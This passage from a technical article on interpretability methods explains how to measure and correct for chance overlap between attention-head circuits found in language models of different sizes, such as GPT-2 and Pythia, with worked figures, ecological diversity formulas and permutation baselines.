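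The one-to-one condition reduces the number of pairs from 16 to 12. All 16 medium heads are within 0.05 of some head in the small circuit, so a nearest-neighbour rule would find a counterpart for each of them. But the three inhibition heads can match only (6, 9), an induction head, and only one of them can be paired with it. Nearest-neighbour rules are common in other settings. For example, *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) compares layers by finding each head's most correlated head in another model, based on attention weights.

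The scores for the same two lists of heads are as follows.

| Matching rule | Matches | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact coordinates, any of the three formulas | 0 | 0 |
| Rounding, either direction | 0 | 0 |
| 24 bins | 7 bins | 0.39 |
| One-to-one, depth within 0.05 | 12 | 0.40 |
| One-to-one, depth within 0.10 | 15 | 0.56 |
| One-to-one, depth within 0.05 and same role | 3 | 0.08 |
| One-to-one, depth within 0.10 and same role | 7 | 0.20 |
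| One-to-one, same role at any depth | 10 | 0.31 |

These figures use only the 16 named heads, so they don't estimate the overlap between the full circuits. They do show how much the score depends on the matching rule, since the same data gives scores from 0 to 0.56. The fall from 0.40 to 0.08 is the most informative comparison. Most heads that match on depth have different roles, so the high positional overlap doesn't reflect shared roles. This happens because every role sits earlier in the medium model, which lines up the small model's induction layer with the medium model's inhibition layers.

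If several heads in the larger model together do what one head does in the smaller model, one-to-one assignment counts all but one of them as unmatched. In that case, it is better to report each circuit's coverage, the fraction of its heads that have at least one acceptable counterpart in the other circuit.

### Overlap measures when the circuits differ in size

Even after the matches are counted, the choice of overlap measure can also change the conclusion. Suppose one circuit has 26 heads and another has 60, and one-to-one assignment finds 20 pairs. In ecologists' notation, $a = 20$ is the number of shared heads, $b = 6$ is the number found only in the smaller circuit, and $c = 40$ is the number found only in the larger.

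| Measure | Formula | Value | Highest possible value for 26 and 60 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | $a/(a+b+c)$ | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Dice | $2a/(2a+b+c)$ | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Overlap coefficient | $a/(a+\min(b,c))$ | 0.77 | 1 |
| Share of the larger circuit | $a/(a+\max(b,c))$ | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The Jaccard overlap between these circuits can be at most 26/60, or about 0.43, which is the size of the smaller circuit divided by the size of the larger. An overlap of 0.30 is therefore 70% of the maximum, a better match than it would be if the maximum were 1. The ceiling is this low even though the circuits take up similar shares of their models' heads, with 26 heads making up 18% of GPT-2 small and 60 heads making up 16% of GPT-2 medium.

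Selecting the same percentage of heads from each model limits the overlap score between models of different sizes, because the larger model contributes more heads. *Translation Heads* (2026) takes the top 5% of heads in Gemma-3 models of four sizes, but it compares sets of heads within each model, where the sets are equally large and the maximum score is 1. Using the same cutoff to compare models would give seven heads in GPT-2 small, 19 in medium and 60 in XL. The Jaccard overlap could then be at most 0.37 between small and medium, and at most 0.12 between small and XL. The scores would fall as the larger model grew, even if every head in the smaller circuit had a counterpart in the larger one.

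Dice gives larger numbers than Jaccard but no new information. Because $D = 2J/(1+J)$, both scores always rank pairs of circuits in the same order. Jaccard's one technical advantage is that $1-J$ obeys the triangle inequality, so researchers can use it as a distance when they cluster many circuits.

The overlap coefficient is 1 whenever the smaller circuit lies wholly inside the larger, regardless of their sizes. This is also a weakness, because a "circuit" containing every head in a model would score 1 against any other circuit, and a one-head circuit would score 1 against any circuit containing a match for its head. The coefficient therefore needs to be reported with the sizes of both circuits.

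In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) used both measures, calling them intersection over union and intersection over minimum. They trained a 58-million-parameter encoder-decoder model on ten string operations, such as reversing a string or swapping its first and last characters, and found a circuit for each. These circuits were made up of individual activations rather than attention heads. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. Pairs among the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting had a Jaccard overlap of 0.36 to 0.42 and an overlap coefficient of about 0.60.

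Two circuits of similar size would give about these figures without any nesting, so the gap between the two numbers is not evidence that one circuit sits inside the other. When two circuits are equally large, the overlap coefficient equals Dice, so a Jaccard overlap of 0.42 corresponds to an overlap coefficient of 0.59.

Nesting is more plausible for the copying circuit, the smallest of the ten, which Mondorf and colleagues describe as largely embedded in the others. The circuits for echoing, repeating and swapping can all copy a string, but the copying circuit cannot do their tasks. A symmetric measure cannot show this asymmetry, but it can be shown by reporting the shared fraction of each circuit separately, here 20/26 and 20/60.

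The score also depends on what researchers count as an item. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) measured overlap between circuits for different tasks by both components and connections. Connection overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15, well below component overlap. *The Validation Gap* (2025) is stricter still because it computes overlap separately at each token position, so a connection counts as shared only if both circuits use it at the same position. Mixing component types can raise the score. Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks make up the vast majority of what two tasks' circuits share, while attention heads are mostly in the parts specific to one task. A model has few MLP blocks compared with heads, so a generous cutoff soon includes most MLP blocks in every circuit.

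*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) provides a reference point for judging whether a score is high. It compared circuits for variants of one task in one model, such as versions with different syntax or subject matter. In every combination of task and model tested, the mean Jaccard overlap between the variants' top 5% of connections was between 0.30 and 0.66. A score of 0.30 between two model sizes is at the bottom of that range, but the size mismatch alone keeps it below 0.43. Connections also tend to overlap less than heads, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

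### Splitting the distance into turnover and nestedness

Ecologists face the same problem when they compare the species at two sites. Two islands can differ because each has species that the other lacks (turnover), or because the smaller island has only some of the larger one's species (nestedness). Andrés Baselga devised a way to separate the two. For circuits, turnover would mean that different heads make up the circuit in each model, and nestedness would mean that the larger model's circuit includes the smaller model's heads along with others.

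Using the formulas that *Maximizing regional biodiversity requires a mosaic of protection levels* applies to species lists, the Jaccard distance splits into

$$\underbrace{\frac{b+c}{a+b+c}}_{\text{distance}} = \underbrace{\frac{2\min(b,c)}{a+2\min(b,c)}}_{\text{turnover}} + \underbrace{\frac{|b-c|}{a+b+c}\cdot\frac{a}{a+2\min(b,c)}}_{\text{nestedness}}.$$

For the circuits of 26 and 60 heads, turnover is $12/32 = 0.375$ and nestedness is $(34/66)(20/32) = 0.32$, for a total distance of 0.70. A little under half of the distance therefore comes from the difference in size. If the larger circuit contained every head of the smaller one, turnover would be 0 and the distance would be 0.57, all of it from nestedness.

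*Evaluating multiple spatial scales to understand the distribution of anuran beta diversity* warns that the second component measures only the part of the dissimilarity that nestedness causes, not nestedness itself. Two identical circuits are perfectly nested, but the component is 0 because there is no dissimilarity between them. It is also 0 for two circuits with no heads in common, however much their sizes differ.

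Ecologists disagree about the right split. Carvalho and colleagues divide both parts by the total number of species, which gives $2\min(b,c)/(a+b+c)$ for replacement and $|b-c|/(a+b+c)$ for the difference in richness. For the same two circuits, replacement is 0.18 and the size difference is 0.52. Replacement is therefore much the smaller part under this method, whereas turnover is the larger part under Baselga's. In *The relationship between species replacement, dissimilarity derived from nestedness, and nestedness*, Baselga argues that the number of replaced species should be relative to the number that could have been replaced, so the rival method understates replacement. *Amphibian Beta Diversity in the Brazilian Atlantic Forest* notes that the two methods can lead to radically different conclusions on the same data, although they gave similar results for its frog data.

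For circuits, this argument supports using Baselga's version when the question is whether the smaller circuit's heads have counterparts in the larger one. A circuit of 26 heads can have at most 26 of them replaced, so the other 34 heads in the larger circuit are not evidence of replacement. The rival version is suited to measuring how much of the total disagreement would remain if the circuits were the same size.

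Baselga's turnover is a rescaled overlap coefficient. If $O$ is the coefficient, turnover equals $2(1-O)/(2-O)$. In the Dice version of the split, turnover is $1-O$, as the formulas in *Revealing Beta-Diversity Patterns of Breeding Bird and Lizard Communities* show. Reporting Jaccard and the overlap coefficient together therefore gives the same information as the split. But the split's parts add up, which makes it convenient for charts across many pairs of models, and Baselga and Orme provide software that computes it.

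### Measures that use scores, ranks or depth profiles

All the measures so far treat a circuit as an unweighted list of heads, so a head that barely passed the cutoff counts as much as the strongest one. In GPT-2 small, for example, the backup heads count as much as the name movers.

Weighted Jaccard uses the heads' scores. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the scores of the $i$-th matched pair, each expressed as a share of its model's total, with 0 for a missing partner. Then

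$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i \max(x_i, y_i)}.$$

Because each model's shares sum to 1, this equals $s/(2-s)$, where $s = \sum_i \min(x_i,y_i)$ is the share of importance that the circuits have in common. Suppose the 20 matched heads account for 90% of the smaller circuit's total score and 70% of the larger one's. Then $s$ can be as high as 0.7 and $J_w$ as high as 0.54, compared with an unweighted overlap of 0.30. The 46 unmatched heads lower the weighted overlap less because their scores are low.

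The overlap score doesn't handle negative importance scores well. GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the logit difference, while GPT-2 medium's head (19, 1) raises it, so taking absolute values will count opposite effects as agreement. The score also understates overlap when one model splits a head's function across several heads. If a head with 20% of the importance in one model corresponds to two heads with 10% each in the other, one-to-one matching counts only half of the shared importance.

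The quantity $1-s$ is the total variation distance between the two sets of shares. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used both this distance and cosine similarity in five Pythia models to compare how the importance of connections shared by two circuits is spread over token positions. In Pythia-1B, cosine similarity fell from 0.995 for circuits found on the same band of inputs to 0.989 for circuits from different bands, while total variation rose from 0.034 to 0.054, or by about 60%. Small differences are easier to see in total variation because cosine similarity is dominated by the largest entries and bunches up near 1.

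Rank-biased overlap uses only the order of the heads. If $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ heads that the two rankings have in common, then

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d.$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls off down the list. With $p = 0.9$, the first ten ranks carry about 86% of the weight. The measure doesn't require a cutoff, and the two models' scores can be on different scales. But it ignores how far apart the scores are, so a head that ranks first by a wide margin counts the same as one that barely ranks first. It also still requires a matching rule to decide whether two heads are the same.

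It also needs a rule for ties. In the comparison by Sheng and Fu, the top-ten Jaccard overlap was 0.666 with ties broken in a fixed order and 0.028 with ties broken in random order. A second scoring method produced no ties at the cutoff and gave 0.006. Any rank-based measure can have this problem, and averaging over many random tie-breaks is a simple safeguard.

Earth mover's distance avoids pairing individual heads altogether. It treats each circuit as a distribution over relative depth and computes the least total movement needed to turn one into the other. In one dimension this is the area between the two cumulative distributions:

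$$\text{EMD} = \int_0^1 |F_A(t) - F_B(t)|\,dt.$$

For GPT-2 small and medium, the distance is 0.16 for induction heads, 0.13 for both S-inhibition heads and negative name movers, and 0.10 for name movers. Here these equal the differences in mean depth, because the heads of each role all have to move in the same direction. Unlike the tolerance rules, the distance does not jump when a head crosses a threshold.

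Pooling the roles loses most of this. The distance between the whole small circuit and the 16 named medium heads is 0.11, and their mean depths are almost equal, at 0.66 and 0.64. The means are close because the two lists contain different roles, even though every role that appears in both is earlier in the medium model. The measure also ignores the number of heads, so a circuit of three heads and one of 300 can be at distance 0. It works best when applied to one role at a time and reported with the head counts.

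| Measure | Question it suits | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, Dice | How alike are two lists of similar size? | Importance, and which circuit the unmatched heads belong to |
| Overlap coefficient | Does the larger circuit contain the smaller? | Everything extra in the larger circuit |
| Shared fraction of each circuit | How much of each circuit has a counterpart? | Importance |
| Turnover and nestedness | Is a low score due to different heads or different sizes? | Importance |
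| Weighted Jaccard | Do the circuits put their importance in the same places? | Divided labour and, with absolute values, the direction of effects |
| Rank-biased overlap | Are the top heads the same? | The size of the gaps between scores |
| Earth mover's distance | Do heads with one role sit at similar depths? | Individual pairings and the number of heads |

None of these measures tests whether matched heads perform the same function. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes a direct test within one model, called functional overlap. It is the faithfulness on one task when only the other task's circuit is intact, divided by the faithfulness of the task's own circuit. This test has no simple equivalent across model sizes, because a circuit from GPT-2 small can't run inside GPT-2 medium without a mapping between their heads and their residual streams.

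Sheng and Fu recommend that circuit studies state the type of graph, the extraction rule and threshold, the scoring and tie-breaking rules, the level of comparison, and the random baseline. A comparison between sizes should add the depth formula, the matching rule with its tolerance, and the number of heads in each circuit. With the two head counts and the number of one-to-one matches, a reader can calculate every unweighted measure in the table.

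## How much overlap chance alone produces

Two circuits chosen at random will share some heads. The amount of overlap depends on the sizes of the circuits, the size of the model and the matching rule. Chance can account for almost none of the score or nearly all of it, depending on the rule.

### Random heads in one model

Suppose a model has $N$ heads, and a researcher picks $k_1$ of them at random for one circuit and $k_2$ for another. Each head in the first circuit has a probability of $k_2/N$ of also being in the second, so the expected number of shared heads is

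$$E = \frac{k_1 k_2}{N}, \qquad J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{E}{k_1 + k_2 - E}.$$

For two ten-head circuits in GPT-2 small, $E$ is 0.69 and the chance Jaccard overlap is about 0.036. In GPT-2 XL, with 1,200 heads, $E$ is 0.08 and the overlap is about 0.004. The exact averages are slightly higher (0.038 in GPT-2 small), because the approximation divides one average by another.

The number of shared heads $X$ follows the hypergeometric distribution:

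$$P(X = r) = \binom{k_1}{r}\binom{N-k_1}{k_2-r} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k_2}.$$

Suppose two ten-head circuits share three heads, for a Jaccard overlap of 3/17, or 0.18.

| Model | Heads | Chance overlap of two ten-head circuits | Probability of sharing three or more heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 0.013 | 0.0014 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |
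| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 0.004 | 0.00005 |

An overlap of 0.18 is modest evidence of a real relationship in GPT-2 small and very strong evidence in GPT-2 XL. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), a study of the heads that models use when a prompt contradicts what they have memorised, gives the exact probability that each overlap it reports would arise by chance.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) applies the same distribution to models with 1 to 24 billion parameters and reports that even moderate overlaps between ten-head sets are highly significant, partly because large models have so many heads. A low p-value shows that an overlap exceeds chance, but the circuits can still be mostly different. In GPT-2 XL, for example, random ten-head circuits share two or more heads only 0.3% of the time, so an overlap of two heads is significant even though the other eight differ.

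These figures assume that circuits have the same number of heads in every model. If a circuit instead contains a fixed share $f$ of a model's heads, then $E = f^2N$ and the chance overlap is $f/(2-f)$, which doesn't depend on $N$. Two circuits that each contain 5% of a model's heads overlap by about 0.026 by chance in any of the four GPT-2 models.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses a cutoff between these two. It looks for heads involved both in lying and in agreeing with a user's mistakes, and takes the top $\sqrt{N}$ heads for each behaviour, rounded up, so that chance produces about one shared head at any model size. Dividing the observed overlap by the overlap expected by chance would still favour large models. Two circuits that share half their heads would have about 6 times the chance overlap in GPT-2 small and 17 times in GPT-2 XL. The paper therefore also reports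 the shared fraction, which doesn't grow with model size.

### Bins and tolerances

Two models of different sizes have no common set of $N$ heads, so these formulas don't apply to them directly. The chance overlap depends on the matching rule, and coarse rules can make it very high.

Suppose a rule sorts heads into $B$ bins and compares which bins each circuit occupies. If every head is equally likely to fall into any bin, independently of the others, a circuit of $k$ heads occupies a given bin with probability

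$$p = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{B}\right)^{k}.$$

If the two circuits are also independent of each other, the chance overlap of their occupied bins is approximately

$$J_{\text{bins}} \approx \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2}.$$

| Heads in the two circuits | Ten depth bins | Ten-by-ten grid of depth and head number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
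| 26 and 60 | 0.93 | 0.18 |

With ten depth bins, a random circuit of 20 heads fills almost nine of them, so nearly any two circuits of that size look alike. The finer grid lowers chance overlap by using head numbers, but these don't correspond between separately trained models. Two circuits with two heads in each depth band would therefore overlap by only about 0.10 on this grid, even if their heads performed the same functions at the same depths.

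The independence assumption is only roughly true. A circuit can't contain the same head twice, so its heads occupy slightly more bins than the formula predicts. Heads that matter for a task also tend to cluster in certain layers. This leaves more bins empty, but it raises the overlap when both circuits cluster at the same depths.

Tolerance rules have the same problem. In the comparison of IOI heads in GPT-2 small and medium, one-to-one matching within 0.05 of relative depth found 12 pairs, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.40. At that tolerance, each layer of the small model matches about two layers of the medium one, and the number of pairs at each depth is the smaller of the two circuits' head counts there. Averaged over random circuits of 26 and 16 heads and summed over the small model's 12 layers, this comes to about 12.2 pairs. The overlap of 0.40 is therefore about what chance would produce,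 and is no evidence that the two circuits have their heads at similar depths.

### The 70% threshold in Mechanistic Validity

Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, part of an online catalogue of tests for claims about circuits, offers a scale for reading overlap between model sizes. The test finds circuits separately in GPT-2 small, medium and large and aligns their heads by role and relative depth. For example, it would look for name movers at depths of 0.6 to 0.8 instead of looking for head (9, 6). If $\phi$ is the alignment, $C_1$ the smaller model's circuit and $C_2$ the larger model's, then

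$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{|\phi(C_1) \cap C_2|}{|C_2|}.$$

According to the documentation, a score above 70% is a sign that the circuit is scale-invariant and reflects "genuine algorithmic structure", a score of 40% to 70% means that the core of the mechanism transfers while the periphery varies, and a score below 30% means that the circuit is probably an artefact of model size.

This score divides by the size of the larger model's circuit alone, unlike Jaccard overlap. In the documentation, the alignment is a function that gives each head in the smaller circuit a single counterpart. The score therefore can't exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's, which is also the limit for Jaccard overlap. Circuits of 26 and 60 heads could score at most 43%, too low to count as scale-invariant. Since Tigges and colleagues found that larger models tend to have larger circuits, the score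 could fall as model size increases for this reason alone.

A looser reading would count every head in the larger circuit that has the same role and depth band as some head in the smaller one. This removes the limit but raises the overlap expected by chance. Suppose both models have as many heads in each of the seven IOI roles as Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, and each head falls at random into one of five depth bands. About 61% of the larger circuit's heads would then share a role and band with a head in the smaller circuit. The eight backup heads contribute most to this, because eight heads fill most of the five bands.

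Besides a sufficient overlap score, the documentation requires the aligned heads to have comparable faithfulness on the same prompts, which randomly chosen heads would be very unlikely to achieve. A circuit that meets both requirements is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, mostly because of the faithfulness check.

Other pages of the project do call for chance baselines. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* includes a null expectation, the result that chance would produce, in the minimum report on any cross-scale comparison. Its *Criterion E6 — Cross-Architecture Generalization* also calls for a null expectation, along with an explicit matching criterion. But the page with the 70% threshold gives no chance level, and no fixed threshold could suit every circuit size and matching rule.

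### Subtracting chance

A simple correction subtracts the chance level and rescales the result so that 0 means chance and 1 means the highest possible score:

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{S - S_{\text{chance}}}{S_{\text{max}} - S_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a correction of this kind for a problem in machine learning. Procedures that choose a few useful input variables often return different sets when run on different samples of the data, and the index measures how well those sets agree. For two sets of $k$ items from a pool of $N$, with $r$ items in common, it is

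$$I = \frac{r - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}.$$

The index applies only to sets of equal size. For circuits of different sizes, a natural extension replaces $k^2$ with $k_1k_2$ and the remaining $k$ with the size of the smaller circuit.

The correction changes scores most when the matching rule is coarse. Two ten-head circuits that share three heads get a corrected score of 0.25 in GPT-2 small and 0.29 in GPT-2 XL, so the model's size makes little difference. But on the 24-bin grid, the circuits in GPT-2 small and medium shared seven bins, and 6.4 would be expected by chance. Their Jaccard overlap is 0.39, but their corrected score is 0.13. The 12 depth matches between the same two models get a corrected score of approximately 0.

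### Permutation tests and stricter baselines

Many matching rules have no simple formula for chance overlap, but a researcher can estimate it by simulation.

1. Compute the overlap of the two real circuits with the chosen matching rule.
2. Draw a random set of heads from each model, with as many heads as that model's circuit.
3. Apply the same matching rule to the random sets and record their overlap.
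4. Repeat the draw several thousand times.

The chance level is the average of the random scores. If $b$ of $n$ random scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(n+1)$.

Drawing from the whole model is often too easy a test, because circuits for quite different tasks may draw on the same few layers. A stricter version redraws each head from its own layer. For two circuits in the same model, with $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$ and $H$ heads per layer, the expected number of shared heads becomes

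$$E_{\text{layer}} = \sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell\, b_\ell}{H}.$$

Suppose two ten-head circuits in GPT-2 small each have five heads in layer 9 and five in layer 10. Random draws of five heads from each of those layers share 4.2 heads on average, for an overlap of about 0.26, compared with 0.036 for ten-head draws from the whole model. An observed overlap of 0.25 would therefore look highly significant against the whole-model baseline but unremarkable against the layer-matched one. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* uses both baselines.

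Ablation effects also need to be compared with chance. *Rewired or Gated?* compares its selected heads with ten random sets of five heads from the same upper half of the network. Ablating the random sets changed the measured behaviour by −0.03 to 0.02 on average, while ablating the heads that favour the prompt over memory changed it by −0.31 to −0.83.

Redrawing heads within their layers can't test a score based on depth alone, because every redraw keeps the same layers and so gives the same score as the real circuits. Testing whether heads with the same role sit at similar depths requires randomising their layers. The within-layer baseline suits rules that also use roles or behaviour.

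A third baseline uses real circuits for other tasks. In Google's Gemma-2 models, Li and Subramani found that circuits for any two of their six tasks overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 when they used one scoring method and kept the top 10% of components for each example. The circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. Random sets containing a tenth of the components would overlap by about 0.05. If a method returns nearly the same circuit for every task, a high overlap between two IOI circuits shows little about IOI. Researchers comparing two model sizes could check for this by measuring the overlap between the IOI circuit in one model and the Boolean logic circuit in the other.

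Overlap far above chance doesn't guarantee that two circuits are interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares circuits for variants of a task in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to keep track of which things belong together. The top 5% of connections in two of these circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.46, about 18 times the chance level. On one of the two variants, its own circuit had a faithfulness of 93%, while the other variant's circuit had only 39%.

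### Ties and the choice of baseline

A chance test can also miss a fault in how researchers select heads. Sheng and Fu found a head overlap of 0.666 between a dense and a sparse model. This overlap easily passed such a test, with a random baseline averaging 0.199 and a p-value below 0.001, but it fell to 0.028 with random tie-breaking.

Many heads tied because Sheng and Fu scored each one by the number of circuit connections that pass through it. The p-value doesn't show that the tie-breaking rule produced the overlap, because the test compares the selected heads with random ones without changing the selection rule.

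In their comparisons between training seeds, the top heads overlapped by 0.53 to 0.95 under the fixed rule. The models have 128 heads per layer, so heads with the same role in two models should have the same number only once in 128 cases. Ties are the most likely explanation for overlaps this high.

The remaining overlap of 0.028 is above the 0.005 expected by chance for ten heads drawn from all 1,024. But Sheng and Fu note that the selected heads are concentrated in particular layers, and two random sets of ten heads from a single layer would overlap by about 0.04. Clustering in the same layers could therefore account for all of the remaining overlap.

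The second method, which avoids ties, scored individual weights and added up the scores for each head. Its average overlap over nine tasks was 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 expected by chance. That average corresponds to a single shared head in one of the nine tasks.

Whether the overlap in connections is significantly above chance depends on the baseline. Sheng and Fu grouped connections by layer and type and found an overlap of 0.163 between the models' top-ten groups. Random groups drawn with equal probability overlapped by 0.126, which makes the observed overlap just significant ($p = 0.040$). When they drew groups in proportion to their scores in each model, the baseline rose to 0.155 and the difference was no longer significant ($p = 0.32$).

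The weighted baseline is stricter because some groups score highly in almost any circuit. It may be too strict, since two models that give high scores to the same groups are similar in a way that the baseline discounts. An overlap that doesn't exceed it is therefore only weak evidence that the models share nothing. The overlap between the dense model and one in which half the weights were zero was 0.326, above the baseline of 0.186.

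Sheng and Fu also compared dense and sparse models at two depths, and neither pair clearly exceeded chance. The overlap was about 0.41 in four-layer models, where chance gives about 0.39, and about 0.14 in eight-layer models, where chance also gives about 0.14. The higher overlap in the four-layer models therefore doesn't show closer agreement. The grouping includes the layer number, so a four-layer model has fewer possible groups and random selections coincide more often.

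### The ceiling set by repeated extraction

Researchers also need a reference point for high overlap, because methods for finding circuits don't always return the same circuit when run twice on the same model. If two extractions from one model overlap by only 0.4, a score of 0.4 between two different models is about as high as anyone could expect.

When Sheng and Fu repeated an extraction from the same model, the top-ten groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. In the sparse model, this is weak evidence of repeatability because the random baseline was already 0.75 to 0.77. Two random sets of ten would overlap that much if there were only 11 or 12 groups to choose from. In the dense model, the overlap was 0.17 to 0.18 above its baseline. The order of the groups was more informative, with a rank-biased overlap of 0.86 to 0.88 in both models, compared with about 0.4 for random orderings.

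*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures the ceiling at five model sizes. Each model had to continue a sequence of random words by copying what followed the same words earlier in the sequence. The researchers grouped words into four frequency bands and built one set of sequences from each band, plus a mixed control set. To extract a circuit, they used an automated method that removes connections one at a time if patching them hardly changes the output. They ran three extractions per set at each model size, which produced 75 circuits in total.

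In the table, chance overlap is $f/(2-f)$, where $f$ is the average share of connections that each model's circuits keep. The last column applies the correction for chance but uses the same-band overlap as the maximum.

| Model | Connections kept | Chance overlap | Same band, repeated | Different bands | Different bands, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.95 |
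| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.95 |

Overlap between bands falls from 0.763 in the smallest model to 0.366 in the largest. Overlap between repeated extractions from the same band falls at almost the same rate, so the corrected score hardly changes. The drop between bands therefore doesn't by itself show that larger models use increasingly different circuits for common and rare words. The larger models' circuits are less repeatable, partly because the method chooses among many more connections. Each repetition also used a fresh sample of words, so same-band overlap reflects variation in the inputs as well as in the method.

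The unstable connections made almost no difference to performance. A circuit from one extraction had 99% to 102% of its usual accuracy on test sequences from another extraction in the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, repeated extractions shared only 21% to 27% of their connections. Circuits can therefore work equally well even when their overlap is well below 0.5.

The researchers also checked whether the method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the rules used separate components, circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.211. Chance alone would give 0.141 for circuits of those sizes, and repeated extractions for the same rule overlapped by 0.789. On the corrected scale, the score is 0.11, far below the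 Pythia results. Circuits that implement different rules can therefore overlap slightly more than chance would predict.

The ceiling is even lower when the two circuits come from different methods. When a second method's circuits were matched in size to the first method's, the two sets overlapped by 0.60 in Pythia-70M and 0.28 in Pythia-1.4B.

When two model sizes are compared, the less repeatable model sets a rough upper limit on the overlap score. A score of 0.35 involving Pythia-1.4B would be close to that limit, while the same score between two models as repeatable as Pythia-70M would be low. Researchers can raise the limit by extracting several circuits and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. In Pythia-1.4B, sets of connections found in at least three of the five conditions overlapped by 0.656.

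### A correlation that disappears within models

When researchers pool results across models, differences in the models' ceilings and chance levels can also create trends. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a correlation of 0.96 between the share of a model's connections that a circuit keeps and the share of the circuit's connections that appear in all five conditions. Among circuits from the same model, the correlation averages only 0.01, so the pooled figure is weak evidence that larger circuits contain more of a common core.

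This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in pooled data disappears or reverses within groups, here the five models. Circuits in Pythia-70M keep about 31% of the connections, and 74% of those they keep appear in every condition. In Pythia-1.4B the figures are 3% and 27%, and the other three models fall in between, in the same order on both measures. On a graph, each model forms a cluster along a rising line, but there is no slope within the clusters. The pooled correlation reflects differences between models, so it isn't evidence that larger circuits within any one model have larger common cores.

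Chance overlap doesn't explain the difference between the models. If five random circuits each kept 31% of the connections, fewer than 1% of the connections in any of them would appear in all five. The models also differ in other ways, including how well they do the task and how many connections they have. Pythia-70M has 1,324 possible connections and Pythia-1.4B has 80,581. Models with more parameters don't always have more connections. Pythia-1B has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410M, and only 10,009 connections. With five models, the researchers could not separate the effects of these differences.

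Pooled correlations also reversed or disappeared within models for 47 of 80 pairs of structural and functional measures, and for 66 of 80 pairs of structural measures and measures of the models' internal representations. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the correlation separately for each model, or by subtracting each model's average from both measures before pooling. For questions about model size itself, the study has five data points, however many circuits the researchers extract from each model.

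## Overlap measured inside each model and then compared across sizes

Researchers can measure the overlap between two circuits in a small model, repeat the measurement in a larger one, and compare the two numbers. Within each model, an address such as (9, 9) refers to the same head in both circuits. This approach therefore avoids matching heads between the models, where the choice of matching rule can determine the result.

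This design compares how much each model reuses heads across tasks. If the circuits for two tasks overlap by 0.4 in both models, then both models reuse heads to a similar extent, but the heads could still do entirely different things in the two models.

### Circuits at different stages of training in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues compared circuits from different points in training. They extracted circuits at all 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used IOI and three other tasks. In greater-than, the model completes a sentence about a war that began in 1732 and has to give a later year. In subject-verb agreement, it has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". In the gendered-pronoun task, it chooses "he" or "she" to match a name.

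Patching each connection separately at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so the researchers used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which needs the same number of passes through the model however many connections it has. EAP-IG estimates how the task score would change if a connection carried its value from an altered prompt instead of its usual one. It multiplies the difference between the two values by the gradient, which measures how quickly the score responds to a small change. The score may respond differently to a large change, so the method averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

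To build each circuit, the researchers added connections in order of their absolute scores until they reached the 80% performance threshold, up to a limit of 5% of all connections. They compared the heads and MLP blocks in each checkpoint's circuit with those in earlier circuits, and smoothed the Jaccard overlap $x_t$ with a moving average:

$$\hat{x}_t = 0.5\,\hat{x}_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t.$$

Larger models tended to have higher average overlap and fewer sudden drops. Overlap was most erratic in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Circuits grew more similar to their final versions as training went on, though the gendered-pronoun circuit sometimes changed substantially late in training.

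Circuit size alone could explain part of this difference. Suppose each component has a 10% chance of being replaced between two checkpoints. The overlap would average about 0.8 for circuits of either 10 or 100 components, but it would fluctuate about three times as much for the smaller circuit. Size could therefore explain the smoother curves of the larger models, but not their higher averages. Tigges and colleagues don't compare the averages with the overlap expected by chance, which is higher for circuits that take up more of a model.

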